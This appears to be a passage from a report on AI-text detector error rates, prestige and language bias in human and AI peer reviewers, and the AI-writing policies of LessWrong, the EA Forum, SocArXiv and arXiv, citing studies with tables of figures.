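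Reviewers who want more than an impression can use an AI-text detector. The fear that detectors discriminate against second-language writers comes largely from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that the detectors of the time flagged these writers' English as AI-generated more often than native speakers'. Today's commercial detectors wrongly flag human writing far less often overall, but there is little direct evidence on second-language academic prose.

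The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. The research group Epoch AI tested detector versions from June 2026 on passages by 99 well-known writers and scientists. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) used old conference reviews. The table covers only texts written before ChatGPT's release.

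| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | Wrongly flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 everyday texts | 0–0.75%, depending on genre | 0–2.4% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages, a third of them scientific | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Saha and colleagues | Conference reviews from 2013–17 | 0% | 1% |

Pangram says it wrongly flags about one text in 10,000, according to *America Has a Pangram Problem*. These tests also found a low error rate, but they are too small to confirm that figure. Finding no errors in 495 texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and it would take about 30,000 texts without an error to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. Jabarian and Imas also chose the best threshold for each genre using the same texts they tested, which makes every detector look more accurate than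 it is. As Saha and colleagues warn about their own test, the detectors' training data may have included old public texts.

None of the four tests gives separate results for second-language authors. Pangram's check of ICLR reviews from 2022 offers some indirect reassurance, because it labelled none as fully AI-generated and reviewers for an international conference must include many second-language writers.

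Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, provide the largest test on second-language academic English, but it covers only freely available detectors. They used 135,389 documents that second-language authors had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2025, each paired with a version corrected by a native speaker. The false positive rates of 13 detectors on the pre-2023 documents ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and four simple methods based on word predictability flagged nearly everything.

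After human editing, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while the rate for another detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Paying an editor could therefore make an author more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector. One member of the team works for the editing company, though the results do not obviously favour its business. The study had no comparable papers by native speakers, so it does not show whether the detectors treat second-language authors worse, but it does show that a conference cannot assume a free detector is safe to use on those authors' papers.

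Detectors sometimes class human reviews as AI-written after AI has polished them. Saha and colleagues had models improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human reviews without changing their content. Pangram classed 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written, and GPTZero 3.4%, not counting reviews they classed as mixed. Translation by a language model led to similar errors, but corrections like those of the grammar checker Grammarly did not.

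Karr and colleagues found much higher flagging rates when they asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Their prompt told the model to rewrite the prose and make at least some changes, so it probably led to much heavier editing than Saha and colleagues' prompt did.

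A flag on one passage is weaker evidence than flags throughout a paper. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, based largely on the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged. However, nobody can safely infer the error rate for whole papers from tests on single passages, because errors within a paper may not be independent. If errors affected 3% of polished passages independently, a polished paper would almost never have more than half of its passages flagged, but Saha and colleagues point out that one author's style could trigger the same error repeatedly.

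### From error rates to wrong accusations

The false positive rate does not tell an editor how likely a flagged author is to be innocent. That also depends on how many papers are AI-generated. If a share *p* of papers are AI-generated, the detector catches a share *t* of these, and *f* is the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*)

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 10% of them are AI-generated, and the detector catches 95% of these. It flags 950 AI-generated papers. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 9 of the 9,000 human-written papers, so about 1% of flags are wrong. If the rate is 2%, it flags 180 human-written papers, and about 16% of flags are wrong.

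An organiser who checks only a detector's overall false positive rate can miss a large difference between groups. Suppose half of the papers have second-language authors, AI-generated papers are equally common in both halves, and the false positive rate is 2% for second-language authors and 0.1% for everyone else. The overall rate is then about 1%. The detector wrongly flags about 95 human-written papers, 90 of which have second-language authors. A flag on one of their papers is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 1% for other authors.

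AI-polished papers can cause more misunderstandings than the detector's outright errors. If researchers had used a model to reword a fifth of the 9,000 other papers, and the detector flagged 64% of these, that would add 1,152 flags. More than half of all flagged papers would then be ones that people had researched and written themselves before a model reworded them. The example applies Karr and colleagues' result for abstracts to whole papers, so it is only a rough guide.

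Judging papers by how they sound is likely to be worse. If 1,000 of 10,000 papers were AI-generated, a reader who spotted 60% of them and wrongly suspected 10% of the others would suspect 600 papers correctly and 900 incorrectly. These rates are invented, but few reviewers know their own, and they rarely learn whether a suspicion was right.

### When a style cue is good evidence

People who judge papers by style can reply that it often works, since papers with a lot of AI text do worse on average. If *Organization Science* had rejected all 473 papers whose abstracts scored above 70% for AI text without reading them, it would have had 10% fewer submissions to read. It would also have turned away about 15 of the roughly 484 papers it invited for revision (3%), plus any invited later from those still awaiting a decision.

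The rule would save reviewers less work than it appears to, because editors had already desk-rejected 70% of these papers, leaving only 144 that went to review. The figures may also overstate how well style predicts quality, since editors and reviewers who dislike AI style may reject papers because of it. And the 15 lost papers would include a disproportionate number from teams based wholly outside English-speaking countries, who submit more of these abstracts.

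Whether the average justifies judging a single paper by its style depends on what else the reader knows. In the signal model, a reader who sees only the prose, a signal with a noise variance of 9, should give it a weight of 10%. After a careful reading, which provides a second signal with a noise variance of 0.25, the weight on prose should fall to 2%. Style can therefore reasonably help an editor decide which of 50 unread papers to open first, but a reviewer who has checked the proofs and data has almost no reason to lower the score because of the word "delve".

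The harm from a mistake also matters. An honest author can recover if an editor responds to AI-like prose by reading more closely or asking a question, but not if the editor rejects the paper. Since double-blind review hides which authors needed a model to translate, reviewers should be more cautious with the cue than its average accuracy suggests.

Reviewers can still criticise bad writing. An undefined term or an ambiguous paragraph is a fault in the paper, whoever wrote it, and a reviewer can point it out so that the author can fix it. But a comment such as "A proficient English speaker should correct them", which Lepp and Smith found in one review, adds a guess about the authors to a criticism of their text.

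Style cues also become less reliable as authors learn to avoid them. When Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed a quarter of scientific passages in which a model had imitated a particular author's style. So someone who wants to hide AI use often can, while a newcomer who openly uses a chatbot to correct their English may not know which words now arouse suspicion.

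## Whether automated reviewers favour established authors

Readers who judge a paper by its style are often guessing who wrote it. Language models could do something similar, because they learn from text in which famous researchers and universities often appear alongside successful work. If the models have learned human reviewers' prestige bias, a conference that uses AI reviews will reproduce it, and so will a reviewer who asks a chatbot for a verdict.

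Researchers test for this bias with audits, a method borrowed from economists who send employers identical résumés under different names. They give a model the same paper several times, changing only the author's name, institution or record, and compare the scores. They can reuse the paper because a model, unlike a person, doesn't remember it from one review to the next. Because each paper is compared with itself, the researchers don't need to know how good it is.

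### Audits of older models

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) audited GPT-4o-mini with ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS*. They combined each paper with 40 invented authors and four universities, two elite and two less prestigious. The model assessed every combination 50 times at each of five stages, including desk rejection and a reviewer's recommendation, producing about 400,000 outputs.

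As a reviewer, the model recommended rejecting 6.7% of papers when no author was listed and 5.0% when one was. A less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points but lowered the model's quality score by only 0.6%. The effect on desk rejection was negligible (0.02 points), and the effects of gender and race were mostly indistinguishable from zero.

The 6.7% is uncertain because only 500 outputs came from the condition without an author. Even if all 500 were reviewers' recommendations, sampling error could be about 2 points either way, which is more than the drop to 5.0%. The half-point penalty is based on far more outputs, but only ten papers. It came mainly from the three biology papers and was close to zero in the other fields.

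Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, used more papers and more models. They took 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted, and had nine models score each one from 1 to 10 with an author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. They also measured preferences too small to change the stated score. A model assigns a probability to each possible score *r* and normally states the most probable one. The expected score takes all of them into account:

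expected score = Σ *r* × *P*(*r*)

If a model assigns a 70% probability to a score of 6 and 30% to a 7, its output is 6 and its expected score is 6.30. If naming a more famous university changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%, the output is still 6, but the expected score rises to 6.31. The table shows how often accepted papers got the higher score with each kind of university. The remaining comparisons were ties, and the last two models had no expected scores.

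| Model | Stated score: higher-ranked / lower-ranked | Expected score: higher-ranked / lower-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% | 56.8% / 27.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.6% / 26.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% | 49.8% / 29.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% / 6.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% | – |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities in their expected scores, but most stated scores did not change. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training may have masked a preference that remains in the models. However, rounding alone would produce the same pattern, because a small shift in the probabilities a model assigns to possible scores changes the expected score but rarely the stated one. The expected scores show a widespread preference, but not necessarily a large one.

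Other signs of status mattered. Each model scored an author with 100 publications at top venues higher than one with none in at least a fifth of comparisons, and rarely did the opposite. Some reviews openly mentioned the author's affiliation. One by Gemini took the University of Lagos as a sign of limited resources, and another called authors from Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". A few gave an author from a little-known institution the benefit of the doubt, assuming this was a first paper.

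### Near the acceptance threshold

Even a small preference can change the decision on a borderline paper. In an earlier version of the study, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) based each model's acceptance threshold on ICLR's acceptance rate and its scores for papers without an author. They then added an author and counted the papers that crossed the threshold, for four of the models:

| Model | Accepted papers that fell below: higher-ranked / lower-ranked | Rejected papers that rose above: higher-ranked / lower-ranked |
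|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 19.0% / 23.0% | 7.1% / 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 17.5% / 23.8% | 6.3% / 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% / 7.9% | 21.4% / 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% / 17.5% | 16.7% / 10.3% |

Many papers crossed the threshold whichever university the author came from, so the bias is the difference within each pair. The percentages appear to be shares of the 126 accepted and 126 rejected papers. If so, Gemini would have accepted 17 more of the 252 papers with a higher-ranked university than with a lower-ranked one, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. For the other three models, the difference would be 8 to 12 papers, or 3 to 5 points.

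Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, tested the effect of whole careers instead of single affiliations. They added invented CVs to 500 abstracts from five fields, and famous names to another 1,000, then had four models from 2024 or earlier score them. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model was the least affected, possibly because it contained less information about researchers and institutions.

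The size of these effects is doubtful. Many abstracts already had top marks, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases only in the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases only in the highest-scoring tenth. Any change to a prompt can slightly change a model's scores, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on rescoring. Adding an irrelevant paragraph of the same length would have shown how much of the change had nothing to do with the author.

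### Two audits that found no bias

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) tested five open models on 200 published papers about organ transplants. The models had to predict whether each paper came from a journal in the top, second, third or bottom quarter of its field. Each paper was presented without an affiliation, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. The affiliation made no statistically significant difference for any model, and the two models whose results came closest to significance did not consistently favour the prestigious affiliation.

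The models were also poor at the task. The best was right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most placed nearly every paper in the middle two quarters, so they had little opportunity to favour anyone.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) has a similar problem. Alharbi had two open models review 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. One model's scores averaged 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, modest-sounding ones, and the other's averaged 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi also inserted errors into some of the papers, and the models were about equally likely to notice them whatever the affiliation.

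But when the models were given only a paper's text, their scores averaged 7.0 for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and 7.2 for those they had clearly accepted. The human averages were 3.4 and 6.8. A difference of 0.06 is more than a quarter of the gap between the models' two averages, so although it is trivial on a scale of 1 to 10, it could change decisions if a conference ranked papers by such scores.

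### Newer models

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones still show the bias. In September 2026, *Who Pays for Open Review?* reported an audit of five newer models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three from Anthropic (Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Each model rated 600 ICLR 2026 submissions from 0 to 10. The author was either unstated or described as "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", a mid-career researcher, or a famous senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

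Four of the five models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the most established author ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the least established author. The difference was 0.5 points for Opus 5. The average difference across all five models is less certain, because the paper gives both 0.32 and 0.18 for what appears to be the same set-up. No one seems to have published an audit of the models released since then.

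These models apparently did not rely less on reputation when given more of the paper, although a careful reader should. The average difference was 0.39 points with only the abstract, 0.32 with the introduction added, and still 0.32 with the full main text.

The models also used a narrow range of scores. Papers that human reviewers rated 2.7 on average got between 4.3 and 5.6, depending on the model, and papers rated 6.4 got between 5.7 and 6.5. The midpoints of those two ranges are about 1.2 points apart. Changing an unknown author to a famous one therefore raised a paper's score by roughly 15% to 30% of the gap between a poor paper and a good one.

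Models do not always favour high-status people. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the researcher from the Global South, mainly when that person's country was poor. Two small open models, Gemma and Llama, preferred the researcher from the Global North. Sharing materials is different from judging research, and a model may treat poverty as a reason to help someone without rating their paper any higher. Still, organisers cannot assume that a bias found in one model or task will be the same in another.

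### What double-blind review leaves visible

All these audits told the model something about the author. Double-blind review should remove most of the effect, except where a preprint or some other clue reveals who wrote the paper. In the ICLR 2026 data used in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, 38% of the papers that received a decision were already online as preprints when reviewing began.

ICLR's records show the effect on human decisions. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores close to the acceptance threshold. They compared papers with the same scores, with and without an author from one of the top 25 computer science institutions. When a preprint had revealed the authors, papers without such an author had an acceptance rate 3.4 percentage points lower. Otherwise, the difference was 0.2 points. The gap arose in area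 chairs' decisions, not in the reviewers' scores.

Area chairs may have recognised the authors, or authors who post preprints may differ in other ways. A stricter test could not rule out chance for the overall gap in those years, but a 2.8-point gap appeared again in 2026 and passed the same test. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the chairs demanded better work from less prestigious authors. If the chairs had, the papers they accepted from those authors should have been cited more than others with the same scores, but they were cited less. Citations may follow prestige, so this doesn't show that the decisions were fair.

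An AI reviewer may find preprints that reveal who wrote a submission more reliably than a busy human reviewer, who may never look. The system that reviewed every paper at AAAI could search the web for related work, and a search on a paper's topic can easily turn up the paper itself, with its authors' names.

Models can sometimes identify a paper's authors without searching. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them, so the team had to alter the titles and abstracts. Those papers had already been published, and some had been in the news, so a new submission should be harder to recognise. Citations can also reveal who wrote a paper, because researchers often cite their own work. Alharbi removed every reference list for this reason, but doing so at a real conference would make the papers harder to judge.

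### When the subject marks the outsider

A paper's subject can hint at where its authors come from. Someone who builds a Bengali dataset need not be Bengali, but speakers of a language are the people most likely to study it. In an April 2026 preprint, *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues examined 15,645 reviews from six sets of submissions to conferences on language processing. These were the conferences' own reviews, not the output of an audited model.

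They defined bias as judging a paper by the language it studies instead of its scientific merit. For example, one reviewer wanted a study of Korean to include tests on Japanese, although its authors had made no claims about other languages. Asking for more languages is fair if a paper claims that its method works for all of them. People with experience in the field labelled 529 extracts from reviews, and the team then chose the model that agreed with them best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to label the full collection:

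| Language studied | Reviews | With any biased remark | With a negative one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One other language | 676 | 14.8% | 10.5% |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 4.2% | 2.7% |

Most of the negative remarks were demands for results in more languages. In others, reviewers treated English as the standard, asked why the authors had chosen the language, or dismissed the work as too narrow to matter. About a third of the biased remarks on papers about a single language other than English were positive. For example, a reviewer might praise a paper for studying a neglected language but not comment on its methods.

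The difference is too large for labelling errors to explain easily, but the exact rates are uncertain. Gemini was given only each paper's title and abstract, which did not always show what the authors had claimed. In the extracts people had labelled, it found 59 of the 73 negative remarks and wrongly flagged 15 neutral ones. Nearly all the papers had been accepted, so the study can't show how often such remarks contribute to a rejection. It also did not compare scores.

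Hiding names does not protect against bias over which language a paper studies. It is not known whether AI reviewers share this bias, and an ordinary audit could not settle this, because changing the language studied changes the research. Researchers could instead have models review the same papers and count the biased remarks in each set of reviews. Models may well make many such remarks, since they tend to reuse general questions that fit almost any paper, and "does this work in other languages?" is one of those questions.

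### Scores that respond to wording

An author's identity matters less if changing the prose can raise a paper's score. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviewers' scores for 60 ICLR 2026 papers before and after a model reworded them, with no new research added. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more papers' scores rose than fell under each of the three reviewing models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

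Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results did not support. The reviewers therefore rewarded a mixture of smoother wording and unsupported claims, which the average does not separate. Clearer prose can deserve a higher mark for presentation, but unsupported claims should lower the score, and a reviewer who checked them against the results would have noticed them.

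A gain of 0.45 points is about as large as the advantage of a famous author in the newest audit, although the scales and models differ slightly. An unknown author could therefore make up for a lack of reputation by having a model reword the paper. Second-language authors might gain more than others if their original prose lowers their scores more, but Baumann and colleagues did not compare groups of authors.

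Most of this advantage would disappear once established authors did the same, as with AI help in general. The papers would also become more alike. In the experiment, the average similarity between different papers' abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5%. This growing similarity could be a particular loss for authors from traditions that present arguments differently.

Authors who write their own prose, because they prefer to or because they don't know that it matters, are the most likely to lose out. But authors who let a model reword everything also take a risk, since some human reviewers now refuse papers that read as AI-generated. An author who doesn't know whether a person or a model will have more influence can't write in a way that satisfies both.

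### Comparison with human reviewers

Only *Who Pays for Open Review?* compares models and people on submissions to the same conference. Human ratings at ICLR 2026 rose with the reputation of authors' institutions even when the authors had not posted a preprint, perhaps because papers from more reputable institutions were better. Ratings rose slightly faster when there was a preprint, by an extra 0.06 to 0.19 points over the whole range of reputation, depending on how the team combined reputation across co-authors. The corresponding figure for the models, 0.2 to 0.6 points on the same scale, looks much larger.

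The models were always given the author's status, in extreme terms, whereas many human reviewers of a preprinted paper would not have known who wrote it, so the comparison tends to make the models look more biased relative to humans than they are. If only a third of the human reviewers knew, the effect on those who did would be three times as large, or about 0.2 to 0.6 points, the same as for the models. But the human figure could also be too high, because authors who post preprints tend to come from more prestigious institutions and may differ in other ways.

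Older comparisons suggest that models are less influenced by affiliation than human reviewers are. The transplantation study cites an experiment by von Wedel and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between affiliations of higher and lower standing, compared with 12.5 points in an earlier study of human reviewers. However, the two studies used different abstracts and revealed authors' identities in different ways, so the evidence doesn't establish whether models or people are more biased when both are told who the author is.

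There is better evidence that AI reviewers judge papers alike, a "hivemind effect" that extends to their scores. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores in their sample, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. They argue that human biases partly cancel out across reviewers, while AI models have the same biases as one another.

Averaging human reviews does not cancel prestige bias, because that bias mostly favours the same institutions. But even a widespread human bias leaves some papers unharmed. Suppose one human reviewer in four takes a point off papers by unknown authors, while a model takes a quarter of a point off all such papers. The average loss is 0.25 points in both cases. With four human reviews each, 32% of these papers meet no prejudiced reviewer (0.75⁴), and an author who submits to two conferences has a 53% chance of avoiding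 prejudiced reviewers at one or both. With the model, every such paper loses the same amount at every conference that uses it.

A bias that a model applies uniformly is easier to find and remove than a human reviewer's. Before a conference opens, an organiser can run thousands of comparisons on the model, which nobody can do with a human reviewer, and can delete the author line if the model responds to it. This advantage is greatest for biases that depend on a stated name or affiliation. It is smaller for preferences about style or subject, because the organiser can't delete those from a paper and has no agreed measure of quality to show what the score should have been.

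## How AI safety forums and preprint servers screen newcomers

Moderators of online forums and preprint servers can see who is submitting, unlike reviewers at conferences that hide authors' names. Several of these sites now apply stricter rules to first-time posters.

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of its research appears first on a forum or on arXiv, so these rules affect who gets heard. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. None of these sites has formal peer review, so a moderator or a detector screens a newcomer's work before any expert sees it. One researcher found it easier to get a safety paper into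 an AI conference than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum.

### The queue at LessWrong

LessWrong's moderators check every new user's first contribution before it appears, and the site tells newcomers to think of a first post as a bit like an application. It also publishes rejected contributions. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that moderators are fallible and often disagree, so readers should be able to catch their mistakes.

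In mid-2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about having discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table showed an average closer to 8 a day, up from less than 1. Raemon replied that the team usually had about 30 new users to process each morning and rejected more than half of them, probably more than three-quarters, for AI-generated text, which would be at least 15 a day. The counts may differ because they cover different groups of users and because the team sometimes lets the queue build up. One user counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026, about 18 a day, so LessWrong may well reject as many posts for AI text as it publishes.

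Chatbots contribute to the queue. One user spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to post such a discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

About eight months after the first count, Raemon reported fewer of these posts but more that were hard to judge. A typical author had a degree in another subject and had spent months running machine learning experiments with ChatGPT. The experiments sounded plausible, but the author usually didn't explain why they should be interesting. Moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these posts were legitimate. An outsider with a real result could easily submit a post that looks the same.

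### From a style rule to labelled blocks

*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025) let people write with AI if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. Authors were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". They could also put unedited AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open. A later note banned first-time writers from submitting any AI text.

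The moderators later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". They replaced it in March 2026 with the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. It uses the term "LLM output" for three kinds of text:

- text that a language model wrote
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited
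- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited

Authors must put all AI-generated text in a block that names the model. This doesn't apply to text that a model has only lightly edited, to code, or to facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help but describes in their own words. Software scores the text outside the blocks and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. Established users were once exempt from automatic rejection, but the moderators extended it to them and lowered the threshold.

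The new policy is more permissive for established users, who may now publish a long AI-written passage in a block. The moderators warn, however, that they are unlikely to approve a new user's post if it consists largely of such blocks, and they have since added that first-time users face "closer to a zero-LLM policy".

LessWrong tells people who are not fluent in English to write the post in their own language and ask a model for a direct, word-for-word translation, with no rewriting or embellishment. The moderators say that the result usually reads well and doesn't trigger their detectors. This helps authors whose only problem is English vocabulary and grammar. Thiel observes that some authors lose readers by ordering their argument in an unfamiliar way, and a model can't fix that without rewriting the post.

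### AI text as testimony

LessWrong's moderators base the policy on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the user TsviBT. TsviBT argues that readers want to engage with the thinking that produced a text, so two identical texts can deserve different responses if only one came from a person's thinking. Someone who asserts a claim stakes some reputation on it. Readers can ask what the person meant, trace the claim to its source, and remember later whether it was right. If a model produced the claim, nobody has asserted it and readers have no one to question.

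TsviBT also argues that authors shouldn't post AI text containing surprising claims they haven't checked. If they have investigated the claims thoroughly, they can write something more interesting themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. An honest author could publish the prompt instead.

This dilemma is weakest for people who find writing difficult. A researcher may have checked a surprising result carefully and still be unable to explain it in readable English. TsviBT replies that a person's clumsy attempt to say something new is still valuable, because readers may be able to work out what it means. Patient readers may do so, but reviewers at ICLR held wrong tenses and missing plurals against authors.

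The essay also claims that models have no relevant mental states, which many people dispute. The moderators point out that their rule doesn't depend on this, because a sentence a model wrote is not the author's testimony, whether or not the model has a mind. In their example, an author is asked why they are so confident of a claim and has to admit that they didn't write the sentence and don't really believe it. Editing by a model can have the same effect, because it often adds qualifications or swaps words in ways that change the meaning without the author noticing.

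Signers of the Reviewer Commitment decline to review mostly AI-generated papers. An argument similar to the one for that commitment applies more strongly to a forum, because a post often reports what its author noticed or found convincing, and readers can't check that for themselves.

TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as the author changes more of the AI text. Responsibility for a text is therefore a matter of degree, but LessWrong's rule needs a cutoff.

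### Where the line falls in practice

Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher who studies how language models work internally, asked whether the new policy covered his own posts. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. As he read it, the policy would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI output. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere instead.

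Moderators replied that they had not been thinking of dictation and that light editing afterwards was fine. They said the posts didn't look AI-written to them and had scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it. A moderator answered that people, including many respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging this, but offered to check heavily edited posts before publication and exempt them if the author did stand behind them.

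Another user's experience supports the moderators, since it shows that an author can be confident of a text and wrong about it. This user dictated two-thirds of a long series, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and reported that the result hardly differed from their normal writing. When they reread the texts later, they found them "basically useless" and replaced almost every sentence by hand. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which had left out too much for readers who did not already understand the subject.

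A rule about wording also misses errors that an author picks up from a model and repeats in their own words. LessWrong's moderators promoted a post about solar storms whose author had used AI for research. A user later showed the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". One moderator conceded that it contained more errors than he wanted, but thought people were wrong to focus on the use of AI. Some users would rather know whether a person has checked the facts than who wrote the sentences.

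Newcomers find it harder than Nanda to get the benefit of the doubt. One of LessWrong's standard reasons for rejection is "Not obviously not Language Model", so a new author can be rejected because the text doesn't look clearly human. One rejected newcomer, who had used a model to rework nearly every sentence because English was their second language, asked whether the ban on AI text applied no matter how the text was produced. Another said that LessWrong had turned down their first post mainly because its style resembled AI output, and worried that moderators would dismiss good ideas before considering them. Both newcomers were describing their own rejections, and their accounts don't show that the posts were good.

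Raemon's readers also discussed why the site might welcome a heavily AI-assisted post from a junior researcher at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, but not one from an unknown person. One possible reason is that the MATS researcher has a mentor who has probably discussed the work with them. This is useful evidence of quality, but outsiders lack that advantage.

Another critic, who wanted the site to encourage research done largely by AI, objected that authors would have to do good work and then persuade people to read it despite the label. A moderator told the critic to look at the list of rejected posts before asking for unlabelled AI text. The critic searched the list quickly and found that moderators had made only about 12 rejections for AI writing by hand in six months. Nearly all the others were automatic. Moderators may therefore never have considered the ideas of most people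 LessWrong turns away for AI text.

### Labels at the EA Forum

The EA Forum also checks a new user's first post or comment, mainly to stop spam, but it relies on labels for AI text. It first asked authors to disclose at the top of a post if AI had written it. Some people added needless disclosures when they had used no AI or had used it only for research. Others opened low-effort AI posts by claiming they had edited the text substantially. Moderators had been checking posts privately with the AI detector Pangram and judged it "remarkably accurate", though they published no figures.

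On 3 July 2026 the forum replaced self-disclosure with automatic labels. A post's Pangram score now determines whether it gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators use broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and have set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see their label by saving a draft and ask the moderators to change it.

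The moderators describe this as a compromise between banning AI text and leaving everything to readers' votes. A ban would hinder authors who find AI helpful for explaining their ideas. Votes alone would waste readers' time, because many AI-written posts look worthwhile but turn out, on careful reading, to contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. The forum lets people writing in a second language use a model to correct their grammar or even redraft the whole post.

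A label harms an honest author less than rejection does, and authors can no longer avoid a label just by staying silent about their use of AI. But a second-language author who uses the redrafting option may get the same label as someone who generated the text with a single prompt.

In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader argues that labels do too little for newcomers. The reader wants to give new authors a chance, but faces 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long and AI-generated, and can't see the labels in the list of posts. Suppose 12 of 16 new posts are AI-generated and someone has time to open four. If they choose at random, on average only one will be by a person. If the list showed the labels, they could open all four human posts. Newcomers who write their own posts can therefore lose readers when a forum is lenient about AI text, even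 if it never rejects anyone.

An author who works more than 60 hours a week replied that the alternative to developing an idea with a chatbot is often never posting it, and called the hostility to AI text prejudiced. Another user suggested posting the idea as a short note, since readers can ask an AI to elaborate if they want. The head of the team that runs the forum was unsure whether any general ban would work. Two authors had dictated their detailed thoughts to a model, which produced a good post that they might otherwise never have written. The team does move poor posts off the front page, on a case-by-case basis.

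### Preprint servers

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most new papers about AI in November 2025 to relieve its moderators. For about three months it turned away papers that tested AI models, proposed new ones or speculated about AI's future, and considered some social research on AI case by case. It published a new policy in March 2026. SocArXiv's director, Philip Cohen, says in *SocArXiv releases AI policy* that SocArXiv wants to keep out "slop" without spending too much time on each paper, and to help independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance.

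Unlike LessWrong, SocArXiv refuses to defer to automated systems. Cohen promises human judgment and an effort to be fair, but not perfect consistency. An unusual paper by an unknown author may have a better chance with a human reader than with a detector threshold. But the reader can also see the author's name and affiliation, and may respond to the same style cues as a peer reviewer.

arXiv has introduced several rules that affect people without an institution or contacts in different ways:

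| arXiv's requirement | What it asks of an unaffiliated newcomer |
|---|---|
| An English version of every paper | A translation, which a machine may produce |
| Peer review before posting, for surveys and position papers in computer science | Acceptance by a journal or conference |
| An endorsement for a first submission in a field | An established author willing to give one |
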